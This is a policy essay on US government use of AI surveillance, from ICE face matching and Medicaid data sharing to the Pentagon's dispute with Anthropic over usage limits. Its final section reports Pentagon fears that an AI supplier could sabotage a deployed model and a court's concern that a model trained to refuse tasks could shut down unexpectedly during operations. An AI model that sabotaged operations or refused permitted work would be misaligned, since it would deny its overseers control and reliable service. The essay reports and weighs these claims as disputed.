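ICE and Customs and Border Protection have used the face recognition app Mobile Fortify since May 2025. 404 Media documented a case in which the app misidentified someone, but one case doesn't show how often this happens. How officers treat a match matters as much as the error rate. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that ICE had told lawmakers an officer could trust a match over a birth certificate. ICE now plans to let local police use a face recognition app to check immigration status, potentially in more than a thousand agencies, as Cox (2026) reports in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*.

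As with the benefits office, competition with China is no reason to rush these tools, so their supporters have to justify the speed by how it helps immigration enforcement.

### What happened to the Medicaid data

More than 20 states sued to stop the federal government from giving Medicaid records to ICE. In December 2025, federal judge Vince Chhabria allowed ICE to receive some details, such as home addresses and dates of birth, but only for immigrants without lawful status. Within weeks, health officials had sent ICE a file on millions of people, including many in the country legally. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) describes what followed.

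Chhabria paused the sharing in late May, after the government admitted the mistake, and ICE was supposed to delete the file. In July the government said that health officials had accidentally sent the same file again. A day after deleting that copy, ICE found that half a dozen users still had the January version. Court filings also showed that ICE had passed the data to Palantir, which says it has since deleted the data. An ICE official told the court that he knew of no other copies but could not promise that the agency had found every version.

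Privacy harms are harder to undo than the wrongful taking of money from a benefit claimant, which the government can refund, as Michigan did. Even if ICE deletes a file, the government cannot make people forget an address they saw in it, and a sick person who fears that a hospital visit will lead to deportation may still stay at home.

The courts have not settled how much of this sharing is allowed. Chhabria has told the states and the government to agree on the scope of his order (Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*). In a separate case, a New York judge refused to block a plan to share aid recipients' information with other agencies, including DHS, because the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm (Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*).

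### Monitoring what people say

In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search the social media accounts of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas. By August the department said it was continuously vetting all 55 million people with valid US visas, using social media as one source. A system that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would flag 55,000 people.

The department measured its success by the number of visas it revoked. That August, it said it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas, mostly for crimes and overstays, and 200 to 300 over alleged support for terrorism. These totals cannot measure whether anyone is safer, because revoking the visa of someone who wrote an unpopular essay adds as much to them as revoking a dangerous person's.

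In September 2025 William Young, a federal judge in Boston, ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. The government appealed. The trial produced more evidence of human work than of AI use. An official testified that analysts reviewed about 5,000 names, mostly from a private website that lists critics of Israel, and wrote reports on 100 to 200 people. AI could let a government apply a policy like the one Young found unlawful to millions of people instead of thousands.

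Some Americans say they have been punished for watching immigration officers at work. Three observers sued in July 2026, alleging that DHS had illegally recorded them and then revoked their membership of programmes that speed travellers through border checks, according to Raw Story's *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (2026). Their claims are still allegations, but court records from Maine show how ICE's data on a person can feed into border screening, as Kimery (2026) explains in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*.

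The effect on people who decide to keep quiet is much harder to measure, because unwritten posts leave no record. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney estimated it using Wikipedia traffic. After the press revealed the extent of US surveillance in June 2013, views of articles on subjects related to terrorism fell by a fifth or more. He could not follow individual readers, so other causes are possible, but the timing suggests that the revelations contributed to the drop.

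### The phone-records programme as a test of security claims

Security agencies often say they cannot describe their successes without helping the enemy. The bulk phone-records programme is a rare case in which outsiders with security clearances checked the claimed successes.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. It received the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. Analysts started with a suspect's number, looked at the suspect's contacts, and then at those people's contacts. For years they could also go a third step. If each person had 75 new contacts, three steps would reach more than 420,000 numbers.

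Officials promised that the phone records would uncover plotters inside the United States. After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in 2013, they said surveillance had helped to disrupt 54 terrorist plots or related activities. But that figure covered both the phone records and surveillance under Section 702. Under questioning in the Senate, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, agreed that the phone records had been critical in only one or two cases.

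The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported in January 2014 that it could not identify a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". It found one case in which the records had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him without them.

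Three of the five members called the programme unlawful and wanted to end it. The other two disagreed, partly because records that show no American contacts can also help investigators quickly rule out a domestic plot. That is a real benefit, but the NSA could get much of it by asking phone companies about particular numbers.

In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme. Congress ended it the next month and created a narrower one, in which phone companies kept the records and a court approved the searches. In 2018 the NSA deleted all the call records it had obtained under the new programme because companies had sent some it had no right to receive. The new programme cost about $100 million over four years and led to one significant investigation. The NSA shut it down in 2019, and the legal authority for it expired in March 2020.

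Other surveillance programmes may work even though the phone records programme failed. Six months after its report on that programme, the same board concluded that Section 702 had been valuable and had helped the government discover plots. AI might also find patterns in phone records that analysts in 2014 would have missed. But officials had defended both programmes with the same 54 cases, and only a detailed check showed which of the two had helped.

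### The 2024 limits and what replaced them

Biden signed *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, in October 2024. He wanted faster adoption too, but a companion document, *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), banned certain uses of AI in national security systems. It also required high-impact uses to undergo a risk assessment, realistic tests, and an independent review where practicable.

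Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, 2026, after Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. The memorandum rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which evidently includes the framework.

| Subject | 2024 framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking people solely because they exercise their rights | Banned | No specific ban, but no "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" |
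| Free speech | No unlawful suppression | No censorship |
| Inferring religion, race or politics from biometrics alone | Banned | No specific rule |
| Letting AI make the final decision on immigration status | Banned | No specific rule |
| Testing | Detailed list for high-impact uses | Required for all systems, with methods to follow |

MeriTalk reports that the White House called civil liberties "non-negotiable". But EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 gives agencies little guidance on how to protect them. EPIC also worries that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", because noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too.

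The old framework was weaker than its list of bans suggests. Several bans covered only conduct that was already unlawful, and an agency with another reason to track a protester could say it was not doing so "solely" because of the protest. The framework also applied only to national security systems, so it would probably have changed little about ELITE. Its clearest advantage was that an analyst could tell from the list that certain uses were forbidden, without first asking a lawyer what counted as unlawful surveillance.

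Trump ordered officials to write a new governance policy within 90 days, by September 3, and to keep it consistent with the civilian rules where appropriate. There seems to be no public sign that they have issued it. A classified annex was due by the same date, so agencies may be following rules that the public cannot see.

Europe has not solved this problem either. The European Union's AI Act bans some practices, including building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and tightly limits live face recognition by police. But it exempts AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because EU treaties leave national security to the member states. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply to the exempt systems, and police who use one for ordinary law enforcement must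 follow the Act. Even so, an EU country's intelligence agency can use AI in ways the Act forbids for its police.

### The agencies' case that existing law is enough

Security officials can reasonably say that the Constitution and surveillance laws apply whatever software an agency uses, and that a separate list of AI rules may only add delay. A court approves the Section 702 programme every year, and inspectors general and congressional committees can examine secret work. According to the FBI's own figures, tighter procedures can sharply cut searches for Americans. Software can also log every search, unlike a clerk looking through paper files.

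The case for letting US agencies buy personal data is stronger than critics often admit. If a broker will sell Americans' locations to any customer, a foreign intelligence service can probably get them too, so banning only US agencies from buying the data would leave it available to everyone else. This also supports restricting what brokers may sell.

Much of what worries critics is legal, which weakens the agencies' case. An official who promises to use AI only within the law could still buy location histories or search Section 702 data without a warrant, without breaking that promise. Courts also have trouble reviewing secret searches. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702 because the people who sued could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. In the Medicaid case, the states knew about the sharing and could sue, but the file still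 spread further than the judge had allowed.

The oversight that exposed the phone-records programme has also weakened. In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it without the quorum it needs to issue a report like the one from 2014. Before the Section 702 certification expires in March, Congress could ask cleared outside reviewers to examine a sample of the FBI's 7,413 searches and count how many produced something useful that a warrant requirement would have prevented or delayed.

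## Weighing whether democratic limits are a handicap, an advantage or the goal

If the FBI needed a warrant to search Section 702 data for an American's messages, some investigations would probably take longer. Some people see that delay as a handicap against rivals that have no such rule. Others think limits like this make a democracy stronger over time, or that keeping them is the reason to compete.

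### The case for deferring in an emergency

Two law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, set out a careful version of the handicap view in *Terror in the Balance*, a book about the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. In extracts in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), they argue that a well-run government has already made every change that would improve security without reducing liberty, or improve liberty without reducing security. Any further gain in one therefore reduces the other. When an emergency makes security more valuable, the government gives up some liberty to get it, then restores that liberty when the danger passes.

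Posner and Vermeule see no reason to expect judges to make better choices than security officials, who know more about threats. They want courts to accept any emergency measure that has a rational basis, which in practice means nearly all of them. They admit that officials can panic, but argue that fear also overcomes inertia and that judges panic too. They also accept that a majority might push the burdens onto a minority, but think it might equally demand too much liberty. They find no evidence in American history that governments fail to restore liberty after emergencies.

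An official who puts speed first could similarly argue that judges should not interfere with the Pentagon, because it knows far more than any court about Chinese drones.

The argument assumes that nothing can be improved without giving something else up. In the Brennan Center's *Foolish Deference*, Aziz Huq questioned whether a model of rational actors fits the real world. The phone-records programme is a good reason for doubt, because it took some privacy from most Americans and produced almost no security. An untested AI system is also unlikely to offer the best available trade-off, since nobody has yet looked for faults that officials could fix without losing anything.

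Courts may also know too little because the government withholds information from them. In 1942 the United States began forcing about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them citizens, into camps. The Supreme Court deferred to the military in 1944, but the Justice Department had not told it about a naval intelligence report that favoured judging people individually. A federal commission later found that military necessity had not justified the camps. Posner and Vermeule could point out that the government closed the camps after the war, but by then many prisoners had lost their homes and businesses.

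In Posner and Vermeule's account, a well-run government restores liberty once an emergency has passed, but if the AI race has no end, this one may never pass. Their argument is also about judges deciding constitutional claims. It is much weaker against limits that Congress sets, because Congress can demand secret briefings and write its rules in advance.

### What China gained from face recognition

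*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence that a state with few limits can gain from AI. The study combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China with almost three million government contracts and the software records of 7,837 face recognition companies.

They used the weather to test whether face recognition reduces unrest. Comparing places with more and less police AI would have been misleading, because police buy more of it where there is more unrest. But police don't control the weather, and some conditions make protests more likely, especially on days when people are already protesting elsewhere in China. If face recognition works, protest-prone weather should lead to less unrest where police have already bought a lot of it than where they have bought little.

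| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Do police buy more face recognition after unrest? | Yes, mostly in the next quarter |
| Does it curb later unrest? | A large increase in past purchases cut the effect of protest-prone weather by about a quarter, or by about half when police had bought cameras as well |
| Do the suppliers innovate more? | They produced about 10 more software products within two years, a rise of 49% |
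| Do they sell more abroad? | They became about three times as likely to start exporting |

A "large increase" here means one standard deviation, a common measure of how much places differ. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not have the same effect on unrest, which suggests that police use was responsible. But police forces chose how much to buy, so those that bought a lot may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure. The estimate for unrest is also less precise than the one for purchases. Beraja and his co-authors do not claim that China's stability or its AI industry depends mainly on this technology.

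*AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) reports that public dissent in China has kept rising despite the surveillance. This is consistent with the finding that surveillance reduces protest, because there might have been even more protests without it.

Only part of this is a handicap for democracies. The Chinese Communist Party gains from fewer protests, but a democracy should not count that as a gain. The extra innovation is a real advantage. Police contracts can give companies access to large collections of faces, so a country that refuses to share such data may well fall behind in face recognition. It would lose much less in other kinds of AI, since pictures of pedestrians are little help in training a model to write software. Democracies can also fund innovation in other ways, as the Pentagon did with the research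 that led to the internet.

### Where repressive AI goes wrong

The political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI gives autocrats a problem they cannot solve with better engineering. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for how suspicious someone must be before the police act. If the threshold is low, the police harass many harmless people, who may turn against the government, but if it is high, they miss real opponents.

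Suppose a city of 10 million people contains 1,000 who are secretly organising protests.

| Setting | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Other people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, which flags 2% of everyone else | 900 | 100 | About 200,000 |
| High threshold, which flags 0.05% of everyone else | 400 | 600 | About 5,000 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian think this explains why China tightens control at sensitive moments and then abruptly loosens it. Their main example is the end of the "zero-COVID" policy. Local officials enforced harsh lockdowns for almost three years, protests spread across the country in November 2022, and on December 7 Beijing announced a broad rollback of the restrictions.

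That example is weaker than the general argument. Party leaders and local officials imposed the lockdowns, so the protests are better evidence of a rigid policy than of a badly set algorithm. The economy was also under strain, and the party stayed in power. Better software would always make some errors, but if it caught 900 organisers and flagged only 5,000 other people, the police would have a much easier choice.

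In the University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”*, Anastasopoulos adds that much of AI's power over citizens is a bluff that works because they believe the system sees everything. He expects people to fear it less once they learn its limits. But a bluff can work for a long time, and the drop in Wikipedia traffic after the Snowden revelations suggests that even people in freer countries become more careful when they think someone is watching.

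Lian has since argued that autocrats still need people to act on what AI finds, and that those people may shirk or disobey, according to the Journal of Democracy's *Jie (Jason) Lian* page. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei agrees that this restrains today's autocracies but fears that AI could remove the restraint. A government could order an army of autonomous drones to fire on a crowd without risking refusal. Lian's argument is therefore reassuring only while governments need human police and soldiers.

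None of this shows that limits help democracies. An American benefits office faces the same choice of threshold when it looks for fraud. Limits are an advantage only if they help the office find and correct its mistakes, or make more people willing to accept its software.

### Whether trust and criticism are an advantage

Some evidence supports Klaassen and McDonald's argument that people resist systems they distrust. In 2021, after the government announced a plan to collect records from family doctors in England, more than a million people opted out of sharing their health data in about a month. The government had to put the plan on hold. A slower start with better safeguards might have given researchers the data sooner.

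But that compares a democracy that earns trust with one that does not. China's government could probably have collected the records anyway. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Online surveys in China reach mainly city dwellers, and some people may be careful about what they tell a pollster. Even so, a gap that large is hard to reconcile with the idea that public enthusiasm requires strong rights.

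Carrozza and colleagues suggest that heavy surveillance and censorship may slowly destroy the trust the Chinese government depends on. This is plausible, and they cite research linking lower trust with more protest, but they do not measure how much trust the government has lost because of AI.

Open criticism may be a bigger advantage. Chinese officials whose careers depend on keeping order have a reason to hide trouble, and Anastasopoulos and Lian describe them gaming the measures that Beijing uses to judge them. Journalists and opposition politicians have a reason to expose it. But exposing a fault doesn't guarantee that the government will fix it. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected Robodebt's averaging while the government kept sending out demands.

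Autocracies can also get some of the benefit. Beraja and his co-authors note that Chinese censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest, and that some scholars think such reports help Beijing learn what local officials are hiding. No study seems to have compared how long similar AI faults last in democracies and autocracies, so the claim that democracies correct them sooner is reasonable but largely untested.

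### Winning by becoming like the rival

Even if limits were a handicap overall, a democracy could still have good reason to keep them. In February 1946, George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent Washington a long telegram about how to deal with the Soviet Union. He ended by warning that the greatest danger was that "we shall allow ourselves to become like those with whom we are coping".

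Amodei makes a similar argument about AI. He thinks democracies should use it for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". This is the values-first argument that a democracy can beat its rival and still lose the democratic values it was defending.

He considers it entirely illegitimate for a government to use AI for mass surveillance of its own people or mass propaganda aimed at them. He is less strict about autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy because both could help defend a democracy. His main fear about such weapons is that a handful of people could control a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

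He also thinks existing law leaves gaps. He writes that it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record conversations in public places on a massive scale, and that AI could then work out from the recordings what most citizens think of the government.

Amodei's rule makes most sense when interpreted as covering practices that stop people from criticising or replacing their government, such as compiling lists of its critics. Two rival armies will always resemble each other in many ways, and using AI to read hospital scans would not make the United States more autocratic just because China does it too.

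Kennan's reasons were partly practical. He thought communism fed on the weaknesses of Western societies, so a confident and healthy society would be harder to defeat. The United States did outlast the Soviet Union while remaining much freer. But it sometimes ignored his advice, as when the FBI spied on civil rights leaders and tried to discredit them. We therefore cannot conclude that the United States won the Cold War because it kept to democratic limits.

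### Whether a defeated democracy can protect rights

The obvious reply is that rights are worth little to people who have been conquered. In *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, Waldron (2009) takes seriously the possibility that nobody can enjoy any right without security. Bessent's claim that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away is an extreme version of the same idea.

The reply is convincing when defeat is a real possibility. Britain postponed its general election during the Second World War and detained some people without trial, but it would be strange to say that the country had already lost to Germany. It held the election in 1945, before the war with Japan ended.

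But the reply justifies dropping a particular limit only if that limit could plausibly contribute to defeat. Tracking Americans who film immigration officers, for example, seems unlikely to help the Navy in the Pacific. The government also has to be able to restore the limit later. A wartime rule with an expiry date is much easier to undo than a face recognition network. Carrozza and colleagues point out that once a country has connected such a network to its identity databases, removing it is hard whoever is in power.

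### Whose liberty and whose security

Politicians often talk about balancing liberty against security, as if each person gave up a little of one to get more of the other. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has criticised this idea since the early 2000s. In a 2007 essay for The New York Review of Books, he accepted that it fits some cases. A driver who has to wear a seat belt loses a little freedom and gains some safety, and nearly everyone at an airport puts up with the same checks for the same protection.

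The image fits badly when some people gain and others lose. In Waldron's example, a passenger complains after seeing Muslim men pray before a flight, and the airline removes them. The other passengers may feel safer, but only the Muslim men have lost any liberty. Measures meant to protect the public can also make some people less safe. In 2005, London police looking for terrorists shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent electrician.

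The total harm an AI system causes doesn't show who bears it. Suppose a face recognition system causes 1,000 wrongful arrests a year. If they fall evenly on 330 million people, each person's annual risk is one in 330,000, which many might accept in return for less crime. If they all fall on a minority of 100,000 people, each member's risk is one in 100. The error rate and total harm are the same in both cases, but in the second, most voters would be accepting a risk that only other people face.

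In *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs* (2010), Waldron criticises Posner and Vermeule for adding up gains and losses in this way. He argues that rights exist to limit what a majority may demand of a few people, so a government that trades them away whenever the total looks better is not treating them as rights. He accepts that a very large new threat might justify rethinking some rights, but thinks a few, such as the right not to be tortured, should be absolute.

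Many of the American tools described earlier involve this kind of trade. ICE's software searches for immigrants, and the State Department's monitoring covers visa holders, most of whom cannot vote in the United States. When officials defend these tools by saying that Americans are willing to give up some privacy, the privacy at stake is mostly that of immigrants and visa holders.

Waldron also questions whether liberty and security are separate. People want to be secure in their whole way of life, which includes not having to fear a knock on the door from the police. On this view, a government that abandons the rule of law makes its citizens less secure. But he admits that if "security" covers everything people value, the word no longer helps anyone think about real conflicts, such as whether a search for a bomber should wait for a warrant.

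He also noticed a problem with the evidence. By 2007 the United States had gone six years without a successful large attack. The Bush administration could credit its own harsh measures, while critics could say the threat had never been that great. The AI race may produce the same stalemate. If China never overtakes the United States, people who wanted speed will say it worked, and others will say China was never going to win.

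### What Americans told pollsters about speed and safety

In spring 2025, 80% of Americans told Gallup that the government should prioritize keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9% chose the other option, developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Gallup worked on the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen the United States in its competition with China, so the result is hard to dismiss as the work of people who want to slow AI down.

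In April 2025, the Pew Research Center published a survey on a related question, whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight percent worried more that it would not go far enough, and 21% that it would go too far.

The wording probably affected the answers a lot. Gallup mentioned slower development but not falling behind China, and most people in the same survey also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Neither question was specifically about government AI. Pollsters could test the speed-first view more fairly by asking whether people would accept a specific delay, such as three months of testing for a fraud detector or a missile defence system, and by stating the likely harms of waiting and of not waiting.

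Polls can show politicians that safety rules are popular, but they cannot settle every question about rights. If Waldron is right, 80% support for a surveillance tool would not make it fair to the 1% of people it monitors.

### Democracies that do not want to choose a side

Most democracies are not trying to beat either the United States or China. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, argues that the idea of an arms race harms these "middle powers" by making AI policy look like a choice between two sides. It recommends that they identify where they depend on foreign suppliers, support open models and use government purchases to build up their own companies.

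In the TIME essay *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) objects that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments regulate it. People in other countries do not seem to trust either rival to regulate it for them. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 27% for China and 53% for the European Union.

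But staying out of the contest is difficult. Fortunato (2026) points out in *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* that the EU has the world's most ambitious AI rules but depends on technology it neither designs nor controls. This does not show that the rules caused the dependence, since American companies dominated Europe's cloud market years before the AI Act. Dependence can, however, make limits harder to keep. The Bennett School describes Washington using its control of important infrastructure to punish governments that do not follow American interests, and cites the US visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner.

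Some middle powers also have good reasons to prefer one side. A country that relies on American troops for its defence cannot treat Chinese and American military AI as equivalent. But it can still refuse to copy either country's surveillance. It can also buy an American model for its hospitals without accepting that its own police must adopt AI faster.

Carrozza and colleagues think the greatest danger is in countries where democracy is already weakening. China took decades to build its system of control, but other governments can now buy parts of such a system ready-made. Carrozza and colleagues name Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia among the interested buyers. A democracy competing with China in these countries could offer tools with built-in limits, such as short storage times for images and a log of every search. Some buyers would choose the Chinese product because it lacks those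 limits, so the democracy would have to decide whether losing such a sale counts as losing the race.

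## Deciding who may set limits on government use: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, the American company Anthropic had to make a similar choice about its own government. It could drop two limits on how the Pentagon used its AI model, Claude, or lose the Pentagon's business. Anthropic kept the limits, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. The courts are still deciding whether that declaration was legal.

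### The "any lawful use" term

The Pentagon wanted a contract term called "any lawful use", which lets the government use a supplier's AI for anything the law does not forbid. AI companies normally have a usage policy, a list of things that customers promise not to do. The new term overrides the usage policy wherever the policy is stricter than the law.

For example, an agency that has bought a million Americans' location histories might want a model to build profiles from them. That would breach a contract whose usage policy bans mass surveillance. Under a contract that allows "any lawful use", the agency could go ahead unless a law forbids it. The government's own lawyers usually decide what the law forbids, at least until somebody sues.

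In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth told officials to put the term into the Pentagon's AI contracts. The Pentagon had already been asking Anthropic to accept it for months.

### The ultimatum and the refusal

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon some uses that it denied ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but it always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human deciding. The Pentagon gave the company a top secret clearance with both exclusions in place, after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

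That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked to be allowed to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but not those two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, began emailing each other draft wording in December.

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree, or he would designate it a supply chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security, which shuts its products out of specified government work. He also said he might get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.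 Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The order to stop using Claude

On the afternoon of February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a firm that cleaned Pentagon offices from using Claude to write its invoices. Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for this ban.

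Agencies reacted quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it the next day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week.

The Pentagon wrote its reasons afterwards. Michael's four-page memorandum is dated March 2, and Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws on March 3. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued five days later.

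### What OpenAI agreed

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It published parts of the contract and, after criticism, announced stronger wording on surveillance a few days later.

| Subject | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | The usage policy, with two exclusions the company would not drop | All lawful purposes |
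| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Technical control | None once the Pentagon has installed the model | Cloud-only use, OpenAI's own safety filters and security-cleared OpenAI staff |

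OpenAI's revised surveillance clause is a real limit, because it covers data that an agency can legally buy. Its weak point is the word "intentional", since officials could describe much of their monitoring as incidental. The weapons clause adds much less, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require a person to approve each strike, and a defence secretary can rewrite the directive.

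Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, and later apologised for its tone. OpenAI's defenders could reply that a company with its own filters and staff can notice a violation, whereas Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. OpenAI's technical control also makes it harder to believe that the Pentagon objected to Anthropic mainly because a supplier might interfere with its systems, unless the Pentagon trusted OpenAI more.

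### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that democratic institutions should set the limits on military use of AI. Voters choose a president, Congress passes laws on what the armed forces may do, and courts enforce them, but nobody elected Amodei. A company that makes artillery shells does not get to approve the targets. If one AI supplier may forbid two lawful uses, another may forbid ten, and a commander who uses software from six companies could have to follow six sets of company rules as well as the law.

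A contractual limit can also cause trouble in an emergency. A base under attack by hundreds of drones may have to let software choose targets and fire, because people cannot approve shots fast enough. If some of those targets could have people in them, officers would have to decide whether the contract allowed the software to fire. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders said in December the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

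Michael also cited a question that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, which media reports in the court record identified as the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Michael as writing that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

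Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only brief supporting the Pentagon in the appeals court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and that judges should still review national security decisions. He objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

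These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another company, and Anthropic never disputed that it could. They are weaker evidence that Anthropic was a security threat. But declining to renew a contract would not have removed Claude from other contractors' products, so the Pentagon did need some way to keep it out of their military systems.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mostly practical. It said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for work in which a mistake could kill people, and that it knew the model's failures from training and testing it. This is a serious warning from the product's maker, but it does not settle who should decide. The Pentagon could argue that its own testers should judge whether a weapon works. The warning would also no longer apply if the models became reliable enough.

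Anthropic said that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Gaps in US law on bought and combined data support this claim.

Anthropic also said the government had punished it for its views. Hegseth had accused it of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Trump had called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". The company estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

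Anthropic's best factual evidence concerned sabotage. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon first runs its own tests on each new version. The government produced no evidence against this and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

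### Two laws and two courts

Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that Anthropic had to sue twice because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under one of the two laws, and that court generally cannot be the first to hear the company's other claims. The laws define a supply chain risk differently.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
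|---|---|---|
| Whose actions count | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert a system | These things, or "manipulate" the product |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the D.C. Circuit majority |
| Ruling | Designation struck down, August 27, 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

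Lin held that Section 3252 is aimed at hidden sabotage, not at a company openly insisting on a contract term. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the record contained only a standard statement that none were available. The risk assessment should have come from the Pentagon's intelligence chief, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

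Lin also ruled for Anthropic on free speech and due process, writing that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling does not require any agency to buy Claude.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. He accepted that Anthropic shaped Claude's behaviour "with noble intentions", but said the question under the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse some tasks has manipulated it in a way that could deny the military a function.

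Katsas answered the point about installed models by saying the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". It will need new versions, and Anthropic trains each one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

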